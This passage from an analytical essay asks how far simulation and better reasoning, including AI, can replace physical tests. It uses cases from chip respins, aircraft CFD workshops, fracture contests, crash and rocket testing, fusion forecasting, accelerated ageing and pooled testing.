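Other faults are electrical. A 2018 Siemens survey found that logic and clocking faults had become less common since 2012, while mistimed signals, voltage drops along power wires, and circuits that mix digital and analogue signals had caused more respins. Analogue circuits handle continuously varying signals, such as those from a temperature sensor. In 2022, nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million logic gates needed a respin because of analogue problems. Only about 16 per cent of these cases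 involved the newest manufacturing processes.

The 2026 participants also reported faults in firmware (the software built into a chip), safety features and security. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a complete system can fail even when each block passes its own checks, because two teams made different assumptions about how their blocks would work together.

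Better reasoning could help with some of these faults more than others. The design and its specification already contain everything needed to find logic faults, so a good enough reasoner could find them all without making a chip. It might also notice that two teams' assumptions conflict. To find analogue and timing faults, it would need accurate measurements of how the factory's transistors vary, and to find a mistake in the specification, it would need to know what the customer wants.

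The surveys cannot show which of these causes explains the recent decline, because many things changed at the same time. Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, says it does not establish that processors, AI accelerators, security or any other single factor lowers first-silicon success. In *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, Semiconductor Engineering editor Brian Bailey blames demand for AI computing that has outpaced engineers' productivity, but he accepts that the data do not identify a cause and that companies may also have been cutting costs.

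### How small errors add up

Chips can fail often even if their designers rarely make mistakes. If a chip has 300 independent parts, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This matches the 2026 survey only by coincidence, because real chips do not have 300 equally risky parts. The table shows how the chance of success depends on the error rate and the number of parts.

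| Chance that a part is faulty | All 300 parts right | All 600 parts right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 1 in 250 | 30 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97 per cent | 94 per cent |

Engineers who double the number of parts in a chip must halve the error rate per part to keep the same chance of success. They could therefore become much more careful over the years without raising the share of designs that work on the first production attempt.

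The same arithmetic suggests that a low chance of success on the first spin need not mean many spins. Suppose the first chips reveal 90 per cent of the faults, and the engineers fix them without adding new ones. A 300-part design that starts with one faulty part in 100 then has a 74 per cent chance of working by the second spin and a 97 per cent chance by the third, and needs an average of about 2.2 spins. A design that starts with one faulty part in 250 needs about 1.8. The worse design is about one-sixth as likely to work on the first spin, but it needs only about a quarter more spins. Real projects may need more spins, because one serious fault can stop a chip from working well enough to reveal the others.

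In the 2014 survey, large designs failed less often than small ones, the opposite of what compounding would suggest. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015) reports first-silicon success for 34 per cent of designs with more than 80 million gates, compared with 27 per cent of those with fewer than 5 million. The pattern held in 2016.

The teams with small designs used fewer advanced checking methods and had fewer checking engineers per designer. In 2016, teams that used more of these methods succeeded more often. This suggests that careful checking can outweigh the disadvantage of a larger design, although the large projects may also have had more money and more experienced staff. Some large designs consisted mainly of blocks that had already worked in other chips, which would make a fault in each block less likely.

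### When another spin is the cheaper choice

The number of spins also depends on how much checking a company chooses to pay for. Suppose a respin would cost $30 million, including the delay, and a design has a 30 per cent chance of working. Another two months of checking would cost $5 million and raise that chance to 40 per cent. This would save an average of $3 million in respins, which is less than the checking costs, so the company would do better to manufacture the chip immediately. If AI could do the same checking for $500,000, the company should check the design before manufacturing it.

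Early chips have other uses too. Programmers can run their software on them at full speed, and customers can try them. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, which also sells chip-design software, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. The article adds that big technology companies designing advanced chips for their own use include the cost of respins in their budgets. For such companies, missing first-silicon success is part of the plan. (Rocket companies make similar choices about how many prototypes to fly.)

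The best evidence that cost affects the number of rounds comes from Thomke (1998). *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products* compares similar design projects that used either fixed or programmable chips. Engineers could quickly reprogram a programmable chip after finding a fault, while changing a fixed chip meant manufacturing it again. Thomke first studied a company in Massachusetts, then collected questionnaires from hundreds of designers across the United States.

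The teams with programmable chips made many prototypes, and the teams with fixed chips needed 2.2 times as many person-months. Thomke attributed just over 43 per cent of the difference to the way the teams experimented. If a programmable project took 10 person-months, a similar fixed one would take 22, and about five of the extra 12 would come from the different approach to experiments. The rest must have other causes, such as the extra work of preparing a fixed chip for manufacture. Fixed chips are also usually smaller and faster and use less power, advantages that a count of person-months doesn't include.

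Thomke's explanation is that simulation is more efficient early in a design and prototyping is more efficient later. At first a design has many faults, and simulation finds them cheaply. As the remaining faults become rarer, each takes longer to find by simulation, until building a prototype becomes cheaper. The best time to switch comes much earlier if a prototype costs almost nothing. INFORMS's *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998) reports that some designers stopped simulating too soon, only because their scheduled time for it had run out.

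These engineers did less total work when they used more physical rounds. An AI with cheap, fast prototypes might also choose to run more experiments than a human team, even if it could manage with fewer.

### Harder chips and more chip designers

Engineers may also use better tools to attempt more difficult designs. Siemens noted in 2020 that chips had become more complex since 2012 but did not need more spins. First-silicon success stayed near 30 per cent for most of two decades, while chips grew enormously and checking methods improved greatly. Companies probably used the better methods to build more powerful chips at about the same risk. Structural biologists may have done something similar with AlphaFold, since they kept depositing as many structures as before.

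Thomke's comparison cannot directly test this explanation, because the projects he compared were similar in difficulty. The teams he studied made more prototypes because prototypes were cheap. The chip industry as a whole, however, may still have needed as many production attempts because its designs kept getting harder. Either effect can stop better tools from reducing the number of physical attempts.

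Better tools also let more people design chips. In the late 1970s, chip companies designed custom chips only for customers who would buy large quantities. *Customers as Innovators* (Thomke and von Hippel, 2002) describes how LSI Logic and VLSI Technology then gave customers software for designing and simulating chips themselves. By 2002 the market had grown from almost nothing to more than $15 billion, and from a handful of customers to hundreds of thousands. If each design still needed the same number of spins, the industry would have made far more spins in total because simulation led to so many more designs.

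Something similar may be lowering the success rate now. Carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips have begun to design their own, and Foster says the decline is especially large among them. They can hire good engineers, but they lack the records and habits that older chip companies built up from past failures. Matt Graham of Cadence, another maker of design software, says some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people to match. Both men work for companies that sell products meant to address these problems, and neither gives separate success rates for experienced and inexperienced firms.

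A fair test of the tools would be to give modern engineers a design from 20 years ago and count the spins they need. They would probably need fewer than the original team did. The surveys cannot show this because each covers only the chips of its own time.

They also leave out the spins that simulation has already made unnecessary. Suppose a processor design starts with 2,000 faults, and each spin would let engineers find and fix 50. Without simulation, the company would need 40 spins, which at four months and $20 million each would take more than 13 years and cost $800 million. By then the processor would be obsolete. In practice, fixing the faults might take even longer, because engineers can see only a small part of what happens inside a finished chip. Modern chips could therefore hardly exist without simulation. It has removed most of the spins they would otherwise need, although most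 chips still need a few.

### AI in chip checking

Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* gives the study's first figures on AI use, from the 2026 survey. Among the 604 participants, 82.8 per cent said they used AI for more than trials, but only 9 per cent said it was broadly integrated into their checking. They used it mostly to trace faults, write tests and find which parts of a design the tests had missed. The definition of AI included older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so many of these participants may not have been using language models.

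The participants most often reported higher productivity and faster fault tracing. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting enough good data, and trusting or understanding its answers, rather than cost.

The survey with the lowest first-silicon success is also the one in which most participants said they used AI, but this does not show that AI makes chips worse, or even that it fails to help. Engineers may have turned to AI because their designs had become harder, and some of the chips were probably well into development before the newest AI systems appeared. The published summary also does not compare success rates for teams that did and did not use AI.

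For now, the reported benefits are mainly savings in thinking time. A team that traces faults twice as fast could use the saved time to look for more faults, which should reduce respins. But it could also send the chip to the factory earlier or start a more complicated one. In the 2024 survey, three-quarters of projects were behind schedule, so many teams would have good reason to use the time to catch up.

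## Simulation in place of prototypes in aircraft, cars, rockets and fusion

Simulators of aircraft, car bodies and rocket engines have to approximate, unlike simulators of digital chips. Companies often announce that a simulation agreed with a test, but an engineer who already knows the result can adjust the simulation until it fits. In blind contests, the organisers prevent this by collecting all the predictions before they release the measurements.

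### The drag of a wing

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) is the standard way to simulate airflow. A program divides the air around an aircraft into millions of cells and calculates how the air moves between them. Most eddies are smaller than the cells, so extra equations, called a turbulence model, estimate their average effect. Aerodynamicists chose the constants in these equations to match measurements of simple flows, such as air passing over a flat plate.

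The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has held workshops since 2001 to test how well such programs predict drag. At the first, 18 participants calculated the drag of the same model airliner at the same speed and lift. *Summary of Data from the First AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop* (Levy, Zickuhr and colleagues, 2002) gives the results, which the table converts to counts. One count is 0.0001 in the drag coefficient, the usual measure of drag.

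| | Drag (counts) | Difference from the wind tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Wind tunnel | 286.5 | |
| Average of the predictions | 303.7 | 6 per cent too high |
| Lowest prediction | 225.7 | 21 per cent too low |
| Highest prediction | 499.8 | 74 per cent too high |

Researchers had already published the wind-tunnel data before the 2001 contest, yet the predictions still varied widely. Morrison reports in *Statistical Analysis of CFD Solutions from the Fourth AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop* that about a fifth of the 2001 results were outliers, and that the scatter was more than ten times what aircraft designers wanted.

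The average was much better. Levy and colleagues attribute about 13 of the 17 excess counts to a known difference between the simulations and the experiment. The simulations treated the air next to the surface as turbulent everywhere, while in the tunnel some of it flowed smoothly. That leaves an error of about four counts, less than the precision of the published measurements. They conclude that well-tested programs were accurate enough for design decisions. But an engineer normally has one simulation rather than the average of 35, and no type of program or turbulence model was reliably better than the others. Some of the worst results came from participants' mistakes, which more careful reasoning could avoid without new data.

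The fourth workshop, in 2009, was properly blind because nobody had yet tested its model aircraft in a wind tunnel. When NASA did so the next year, the model's lift and its tendency to pitch up or down differed from most of the predictions. Researchers later traced part of the gap to the support that held the model and the twisting of its wings under load, both of which most participants had left out.

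At the seventh workshop, in 2022, the organisers gave participants the measured shape of the bent wing. Tinoco and Keye describe 33 sets of results from 18 teams in *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model*. Near cruising conditions, where the air follows the surface of the wing smoothly, the predictions were practically identical once Tinoco and Keye had shifted each set to match the experiment at one point. At steeper angles, a shock wave makes the air separate from the wing, and the predictions spread out. At the steepest angle, the predicted lift coefficients differed by 0.05, a tenth of the value at cruise.

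The predictions of pitching varied too, which matters for safety because an aircraft's nose can rise suddenly when the flow separates. A few teams matched the measurements very well even there, but Tinoco and Keye could not explain why. A designer with a new aircraft would therefore not have known which of the 33 to believe. Many of the simulations also predicted too much lift near the back of the wing, so agreement between programs does not prove that they are right.

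Simulations of separated flow have improved since then. Aerospace America, the AIAA's magazine, describes newer simulations in which government, industry and commercial programs gave consistent values for an aircraft's maximum lift. The simulations had to include the details of the wind tunnel to agree well with the experiment. Some scatter remains, though, and AIAA gave the eighth drag workshop, planned for June 2026, a working group on its causes.

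Car makers have a similar problem with wheels, where the air is highly disturbed. *DrivAerRim* (2026) compares predictions from four turbulence models with the measured drag reduction from closing the gaps in a car's wheel rims. All four predicted a reduction. Two came close to the measured value, and the other two predicted more than double. An engineer could have used any of the four to choose between open and closed rims, but only the two accurate ones to decide whether the saving was worth the cost.

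More computing might help with some of these flows. Hetmann and Mockett (2026), in *A joint error metric for scoring CFD against wind tunnel data*, combine the errors in pressure, air speed and force into a single score for a car aerodynamics contest. The organisers can then plot each simulation's error against the amount of computing it used. If the simulations that used more computing turn out to be much more accurate, faster computers could reduce the number of wind-tunnel tests even if engineers reasoned no better.

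### When metal tears

Engineers can calculate very well how a steel part bends under a small load, but calculating where and when it will tear is much harder, because tearing depends on tiny flaws and on how the metal stretches around them. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has run three blind contests, called the Sandia Fracture Challenges, on this problem.

The organisers give each team measurements from simple samples of a metal. The teams use the measurements to set the constants in their simulations, then predict what will happen to a more complicated part made of the same metal. In the first contest, in 2012, thirteen teams predicted how a crack would start and spread in an ordinary commercial alloy. Their methods ranged from short engineering calculations to elaborate simulations, and their answers varied widely.

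Fourteen teams entered the second contest and predicted the crack's path, the greatest force the part would withstand, and how far it would stretch before a crack began. Three laboratories tested the part independently, which showed how much of the disagreement could be due to measurement. Boyce reports that the teams represented the grips and loads on the part inconsistently and had trouble setting their models' constants from the limited data an engineer would typically have. They also needed to account for heat, because metal warms when it deforms quickly.

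The third contest, in 2017, used a 3D-printed steel bar with holes and internal cavities that no conventional machine could have cut. According to Kramer, Boyce and colleagues in *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, the teams received extensive data, including stretching tests on samples printed on the same tray and maps of the metal's crystal structure. *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* reports that participants generally did better than in the earlier contests and attributes this to more mature models and lessons learned from those contests. Part of the improvement therefore came from more physical testing, through the earlier contests and possibly also through the richer data.

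### Wings for Boeing's airliners

Aircraft designers often cite Boeing's wing development as proof that simulation replaces prototypes. In the usual account, Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009.

Boeing's own documents support the claim that the number of wings tested for a new airliner fell greatly, but they give different starting figures. In *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, Ball (2008), a chief engineer at Boeing, charts a fall from 77 wings for the 767 to 38, 18 and then 11 for the 787. Boeing (2003) quotes the head of the 787 programme, then called the 7E7, as saying the company tested "more than 50" wing configurations for the 767. Boeing (2004) says it had tested as many as 60 wings in the past, and Aviation Week's *Boeing Maps Out Wind-Tunnel Testing for 7E7* gives 50 to 60 for the 767. Depending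 on the starting figure, the reduction was between about fivefold and sevenfold. The starting figures may differ because the sources count small changes to a wing differently.

Ball's chart also shows the number of simulations rising to 60 times its earlier level. Boeing's engineers probably looked at far more wing shapes than before, even though they built fewer.

Each wing seems to have gone through a very large number of tunnel tests. Boeing planned more than 15,000 hours in wind tunnels for the 787, or about eight months in four tunnels running 16 hours a day. A wing that performs well at cruise still needs tests with its flaps in different positions, at low speeds for take-off and landing, and in unusual conditions where simulations are less reliable. Boeing gave no comparable figure for the 767, so these documents don't show whether total tunnel time fell. The number of rounds is also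 unclear, because a company can test several wings in one visit to a tunnel, as Boeing did with four wings in its first high-speed round for the 787.

Other parts of the aircraft caused more trouble than the shape of the wing. In May 2009 engineers loaded the wings of a full-size airframe on the ground and found damage where the wings joined the body, which their computer models had not predicted. Boeing postponed the first flight to reinforce the join. Six aircraft then spent about 20 months in flight tests before regulators approved the design.

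Even those tests missed a serious fault. Boeing had estimated that a 787 battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice in nine days, before the fleet had flown a total of 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures by then would have been no more than about one in 20,000. Regulators grounded the aircraft for about three months.

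Flight tests also revealed an aerodynamic fault in an American fighter, the F/A-18E/F. It sometimes rolled without any command from the pilot while manoeuvring near the speed of sound, because the air separated from one wing before the other (Anderson, 2012). Engineers then studied whether CFD could predict the loss of lift that caused the roll. The fault occurred in the kind of flow on which the drag workshop's teams disagreed most.

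### Crashing cars on a computer

A crash test destroys a prototype that may have taken months to build, so car makers have a strong reason to simulate crashes. Stefan Thomke, who compared the chip projects described earlier, also studied a BMW team working on side-impact protection. The team simulated 91 crashes and improved the car's protection by about 30 per cent, then crashed two physical prototypes to check the result. According to Thomke, the two prototypes cost more than all 91 simulations together.

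The pillar between the front and rear doors kept folding near the bottom. Most engineers would have strengthened it there, but in the simulations this made the result worse. Because a failed simulation cost little, the team could try weakening part of the pillar instead. BMW would have tested far fewer designs without simulation, so the project did not save 89 physical crashes, but it probably found a better design than the same number of physical tests would have allowed.

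These simulations were reliable because car makers had crashed thousands of real cars in similar ways. Their designs did less well in 2012, when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American testing body, introduced a new kind of crash test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested were rated good or acceptable, although the industry had simulated frontal crashes for decades.

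Manufacturers changed their designs and the ratings improved. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The simulators may still have been accurate, since engineers had mostly designed for the crash they knew the institute would test, and a simulator can predict only the crashes that engineers choose to run.

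### The fusion forecast

On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of energy from nuclear fusion with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. It was the first laboratory experiment to get more energy out of a fusion target than the laser put in, which the facility calls ignition. Before the shot, a team there had forecast a probability of more than 70 per cent that it would achieve ignition, as Brian Spears and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* in 2025.

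The laser heats the inside of a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays. These burn away the outside of a capsule about the size of a peppercorn and drive the rest inwards, crushing the hydrogen fuel in the middle. Tiny bumps on the capsule or differences between the laser beams can spoil the result, and scientists cannot measure all of them in advance.

The forecasters dealt with this by combining simulations with earlier shots:

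1. They simulated many versions of the experiment with different imperfections.
2. They trained a neural network to imitate the simulator, so that they could get many more results quickly.
3. They worked out which imperfections would best explain the results of recent shots.
4. They applied the same range of imperfections to the new design and calculated how often it would ignite.

Earlier forecasts for the National Ignition Facility had failed badly. When it opened in 2009, simulations suggested that its first main design would ignite. Scientists worked on that design until 2012 without coming close to ignition, and the capsules typically produced several times fewer neutrons than the simulations predicted. In August 2021 a different design produced about 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.9 megajoules of laser light. Scientists tried to repeat the result over the following months,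 but their best attempts produced only about half as much energy.

The 2022 forecast was easier in one important way, because the forecasters had results from similar capsules. The new design modified the 2021 one, with a thicker capsule and more laser energy. In 2009, nobody had yet compressed a capsule at the facility. The programme still needed its rounds of physical experiments, because the later forecast relied on their results.

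A single success is also weak evidence for a probability. If one forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance and another gives it 50 per cent, the event happening favours the first forecast by a factor of only 1.4. But the physics was certainly sound enough to build on. The facility reached 3.88 megajoules in July 2023 and 8.6 in April 2025, although it needed further shots to get there.

### Two ways to develop a rocket

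NASA and SpaceX have developed very large rockets in seemingly opposite ways. NASA analysed its Space Launch System for years and expected the first launch to work. SpaceX launched early versions of Starship expecting to lose some of them, and changed the design after each flight.

| | Space Launch System | Starship |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Congress ordered it in 2010 | SpaceX presented an early design in 2016 |
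| First full launch | November 2022 | April 2023 |
| Full launches until both stages did their main job | 1 | 4 |
| Spending by about the first launch | About $24 billion | More than $3 billion |
| Reuse | None | Both stages, when finished |

The Space Launch System reached orbit on its first attempt, though about six years later than Congress had asked. It also relied heavily on earlier physical work. Its main engines had flown on the Space Shuttle, and its boosters were longer versions of the Shuttle's. NASA test-fired the complete core stage on the ground twice, because the first firing stopped after about a minute instead of the planned eight. The success is therefore weak evidence of how well analysis works without testing.

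The Orion capsule that it carried round the Moon landed safely, but pieces of its heat shield had broken away in more than 100 places. NASA found that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. Ground tests had missed the fault because they heated the material faster than the flight did, which made it porous enough to let the gas escape.

Aerospace America describes how engineers later used a simulation to reproduce the rocket's structural vibrations from that flight. Matching a known result is weaker evidence than a blind prediction, but it lets engineers check the program before they use it on the next rocket.

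SpaceX lost four prototypes of Starship's upper stage in short flights before one landed intact in May 2021. In the first full launch, in 2023, the rocket lost control and broke up after about four minutes, and its exhaust tore up the concrete under the launch pad. Elon Musk, the company's head, said engineers had wrongly expected the concrete to survive one launch. They had based that expectation on an engine test on the same pad at about half thrust.

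In the fourth launch, in June 2024, both stages made controlled landings at sea for the first time, and in the fifth the launch tower caught a returning booster. SpaceX then introduced a redesigned upper stage and lost it in each of its first three launches. In the first, vibration was several times stronger than in ground tests and probably caused fuel leaks. The tenth and eleventh launches, in August and October 2025, went well, but none of the 11 put a working payload into orbit.

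The two programmes had different aims, so the table does not show that flying early is cheaper. NASA wanted a rocket that could soon carry people, and it began with engines and boosters that already worked. SpaceX wanted to reuse the whole rocket and had to develop a new engine. The spending figures also cover different things, and SpaceX continued to spend heavily after its first launch. As with chips, the number of attempts was partly a choice. NASA risked public money and could not easily explain repeated explosions to Congress, while SpaceX could afford to lose cheap steel prototypes.

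Older rockets add to the doubt. The American Saturn V succeeded on its first launch in 1967, after engineers had fired each stage extensively on the ground. The Soviet N1, also built to reach the Moon, failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972, and its engineers had never fired the complete first stage on the ground. This comparison seems to favour thorough testing before flight, but it too covers only two rockets, and the Soviet programme had less money and time. Settling the matter would take many similar projects with the method chosen at random, which is too expensive to do with rockets.

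### A computer-generated engine

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, reported in June 2024 that a rocket engine designed by its software had worked at the first attempt. The software, Noyron, uses built-in physical formulas and engineers' design rules to work out a complete shape from requirements such as thrust and fuel, without a person drawing each part. LEAP 71 said the engine took less than two weeks to design. Another company 3D-printed it in copper, and it produced about five kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift half a tonne, in firings of up to 12 seconds.

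The engine fired at the British test site of a separate company, Airborne Engineering, so outsiders saw it run. But most press reports repeat LEAP 71's own account of how it designed the engine and how many attempts it needed. In December 2024 LEAP 71 reported that a second engine, with an unusual shape called an aerospike, had also fired at the first attempt.

These results are impressive for the time they took, and they are a good example of thinking time falling sharply. They are weak evidence of reliability, because two successes in two attempts rule out only failure rates above about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A launch company would also need an engine to run for minutes and restart without cracking. Small engines burning kerosene and liquid oxygen have existed since the mid-twentieth century, so the formulas and rules in the software summarise a long history of physical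 tests.

### Why simulators need earlier tests

In most of these cases, simulations worked well for designs close to ones that engineers had already tested, and did worse when the design or its conditions were new.

Suppose a wing has a measured drag of 280 counts, while a simulation of it gives 297. The same program gives 290 for a new, slightly different wing. Taken alone, that number would make the new wing look worse than the old one. But the program was 17 counts too high for the old wing, and it probably makes much the same error for the new one. The designer can therefore use

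predicted drag = measured drag of the old wing + (simulated new − simulated old)

which gives 280 + (290 − 297), or 273 counts. The errors cancel if they are the same for both wings. If air separates from the new wing but not from the old one, they are no longer the same, and the correction may make the prediction worse.

Tinoco and Keye found that simulations and wind tunnels both predict differences between designs better than absolute values. *Summary of DLR Results from the Seventh AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop* (2024), from the German aerospace centre, adds that these differences can be predicted near cruise and wherever the flow stays attached, but are hard to predict in more extreme conditions.

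Engineers also learn from earlier tests how to set up a simulation. In the 2022 workshop, some teams used software that placed smaller cells automatically, but this worked little better than standard grids. Tinoco and Keye explain that engineers had already spent decades working out where to put the cells for a simple wing and body. They expect the automatic method to help more with unfamiliar shapes.

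AI models trained on simulations and measurements have the same dependence. Duraisamy points out that they have become very good at short-term weather forecasts, but only after more than 50 years of work on weather simulators and on ways to feed sensor data into them. In his paper on scientific discovery, he adds that current AI systems do well within the range of their training data but struggle outside it, where most discoveries lie.

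If simulation keeps reducing the number of tests, engineers may have less experience with which to judge the simulations. Ball raised this worry in 2008, asking where "gut feel" would come from with more simulation and less testing. He also noted that regulators still required companies to demonstrate an aircraft's safety physically, and asked when regulators would accept a simulation instead.

With enough computing power, a more capable reasoner could simulate airflow in much finer detail and rely less on fitted constants. It might also replace full-sized tests with small experiments, such as heating samples of heat-shield material at several rates. Known physics could explain the gas behind the Orion fault, but someone would have had to suspect beforehand that slower heating could be worse in order to choose that experiment.

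Such a reasoner could also avoid some rounds of experiments by staying close to known designs, for example by choosing a small kerosene engine over a more efficient type that nobody has built.

### Which cases become known

Case histories make simulation look better than it is if companies publicise their successes more often than their failures. Suppose 100 teams each design an engine by computer and 30 of the engines work first time. If 20 of the successful teams and three of the unsuccessful ones announce their results, the public will hear of 20 successes in 23 attempts, an apparent success rate of 87 per cent when the real rate is 30 per cent.

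The evidence on Boeing's wing counts and LEAP 71's engines comes from organisations with a reason to advertise their methods. A failed test of a private company's engine may never become public, while investigators publish reports on faults in airliners. Comparisons between industries can therefore reflect how much each has to disclose. There is also a bias against simulation, because nobody writes about prototypes that engineers never built after a simulation showed they would fail.

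Blind contests are much less open to these biases, since the organisers see every prediction that teams submit. Some bias remains, because teams volunteer and can withdraw if their simulation goes badly. The organisers also choose problems that many teams can attempt, which are usually simpler than a complete aircraft.

Companies and laboratories could record a forecast before every important test, as drug companies register clinical trials. The fusion forecast was made in advance, but readers would learn more from a list of forecasts for every shot. By the usual statistical standards, readers would need about 47 forecasts of 70 per cent to tell a team whose forecasts come true 70 per cent of the time from one whose forecasts come true only half the time.

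## Making the physical test itself shorter

When no calculation can replace a physical test, researchers may still be able to get its result sooner. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest finding a faster test that is just as reliable, running many weaker tests at once, answering several questions with one test, building faster instruments, or making something that works whichever answer is right. People already do all of these, so there is evidence of what each one saves and what its drawbacks are.

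### Ageing electronics in an oven

A chip maker that wants to know whether its chips will last ten years cannot wait ten years to find out. Heat speeds up many of the processes that wear out electronics, so engineers run chips in an oven and calculate how much normal use the test represents. They use a formula named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius:

speed-up = exp[(*E* ÷ *k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

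Here *T*₁ is the temperature in normal use and *T*₂ the temperature in the oven, both in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). *E* is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the process responds to heat, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C. Ten years of aging in normal use therefore takes about 47 days in the oven.

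Chip makers use this calculation. Analog Devices' *details of reliability calculations* gives a speed-up of 77 for the same temperatures, so a standard 1,000-hour test represents almost nine years of use. At 150°C the speed-up is 258, and simulating ten years of use would take two weeks.

The result depends heavily on the activation energy. If the true value were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the speed-up would be about 22, and the 47-day test would represent less than three years. Each way a chip can fail has its own activation energy, so no single speed-up applies to all of them. Steady heat also does not reproduce damage from vibration, damp or repeated switching on and off, and extreme heat can cause faults that would never occur under ordinary conditions. Meeker and Escobar (1998), in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, warn that predicting lifetime in normal use from harsher tests always involves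 extrapolation.

General Electric made an expensive mistake of this kind in the 1980s. It ran about 600 of its new refrigerator compressors for two months, under conditions meant to represent five years of use, and none failed. The refrigerators went on sale in 1986, the compressors soon began to wear out, and the company had to replace more than a million. Technicians who took apart some of the test compressors had seen signs of overheating and wear, but senior managers did not act on them. Better reasoning could have prevented the mistake without further tests.

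*Reliability Design and Case Study of a Refrigerator Compressor* (Woo, Pecht and O'Neal, 2009) describes a more successful test of another compressor. During the laboratory test, the crankshaft wore down and the compressor locked. Units that had failed in use showed similar damage, which is good evidence that the test reproduced the real fault. But engineers can make this comparison only after some products have failed in use.

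### Many weaker tests

If three quick tests are each right 90 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority answer will be right about 97 per cent of the time. Even if each test is right only 60 per cent of the time, about 65 independent tests are enough for the majority answer to be right 95 per cent of the time.

However, similar tests often give the same wrong results. The standard way to find out whether a chemical causes cancer is to give it to rats and mice for two years. Tests on bacteria or cells take days or weeks, and show whether the chemical damages genes. In 1987 Raymond Tennant and colleagues compared four of these quick tests on 73 chemicals already tested in animals. Each agreed with the animal results about 60 per cent of the time, and no combination did much better than the bacterial test alone. Since all four detected genetic damage, their results tended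 to match one another even when they didn't match the animal results. Quick tests with different weaknesses might do better, but researchers would need some long-term results to check them.

### Several questions in one test

During the Second World War, the US authorities tested draftees' blood for syphilis. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing several men's samples and testing the mixture. If it was negative, none of those men had syphilis, and if it was positive, the laboratory would test each of them separately.

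If a share *p* of the samples is positive and each pool contains *n* samples, the average number of tests per sample is

1/*n* + 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The first term is each sample's share of the pooled test, and the rest is the chance that its pool is positive and the sample needs retesting. If one sample in 100 is positive and each pool contains 11 samples, this gives 0.091 + 0.105, or about 0.20 tests per sample. A laboratory with 1,100 samples would test 100 pools, find 10 or 11 positive, and retest about 115 samples, which makes about 215 tests in all.

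The saving shrinks as positive samples become more common, as Dorfman's figures show.

| Positive samples | Best pool size | Tests compared with testing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 11 | 20 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 5 | 43 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 3 | 72 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 3 | 99 per cent |

Pooling requires fewer tests but adds a round of testing, so it saves time only when the laboratory is short of capacity. A machine that handles 200 samples per run would need six runs to test 1,100 samples separately, but usually only two with pooling. A machine with room for all 1,100 would need one run without pooling and two with it.

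Dorfman ignored testing errors, but mixing dilutes a positive sample and makes it harder to detect. Burtniak, Hedley and colleagues (2023), in *Dorfman pooling enhances SARS-CoV-2 large-scale community testing efficiency*, mixed single positive Covid samples with negative ones. The test detected 46 of 47 positives in pools of eight, but only 31 of 37 in pools of 16, and the ones it missed contained little virus. *Flexible upscaling of laboratory PCR testing capacity at the Robert Koch Institute* reports that Germany's public health institute used pools of only two or four to limit handling errors and loss of signal, although pools of ten would have saved more tests.

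Cleverer analysis can remove the extra round. Suppose a laboratory has 100 samples, of which at most one is positive. It numbers them from 1 to 100 in binary, which takes seven digits, and makes one pool for each digit from the samples that have a 1 in that place. The seven results give the binary digits of the positive sample's number, so the laboratory finds it with seven tests in one round. But these pools contain up to 50 samples, which could dilute a weak positive too much to detect, and two positive samples could give a misleading number. Burtniak and colleagues mention a more practical method, Tapestry pooling, which puts each sample in three pools and uses an algorithm to decode the results. The samples take more work to prepare, but the laboratory does not need a second round.

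### When to test side by side

Testing designs side by side takes fewer rounds but usually more tests. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, calculated the cheapest compromise for a simple problem in which exactly one of *N* designs works, each test costs *c*, and each round adds a delay costing *d*. The engineer tests the designs in batches, starting with the most likely to work, and stops once one works.

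The best plan depends on how *c* compares with *d*. If testing every design costs less than one round of delay, the engineer should test them all at once. If a single test costs more than about *N*/2 rounds of delay, the engineer should test one at a time. Between these extremes, the best number of batches is roughly

½ + √(¼ + 2*Nc*/*d*)

rounded down, and each batch should have a smaller chance of containing the right design than the one before.

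For example, an engineer has 100 equally promising designs, each test costs $1,000, and each week-long round costs $10,000 in delay. The formula gives exactly five batches, but in this borderline case the fifth is empty, so the best plan is to test 40 designs, then 30, then 20, then 10.

| Plan | Average time | Average number of tests | Average cost, including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 50.5 weeks | 50.5 | $555,500 |
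| Batches of 40, 30, 20 and 10 | 2 weeks | 65 | $85,000 |
| All at once | 1 week | 100 | $110,000 |

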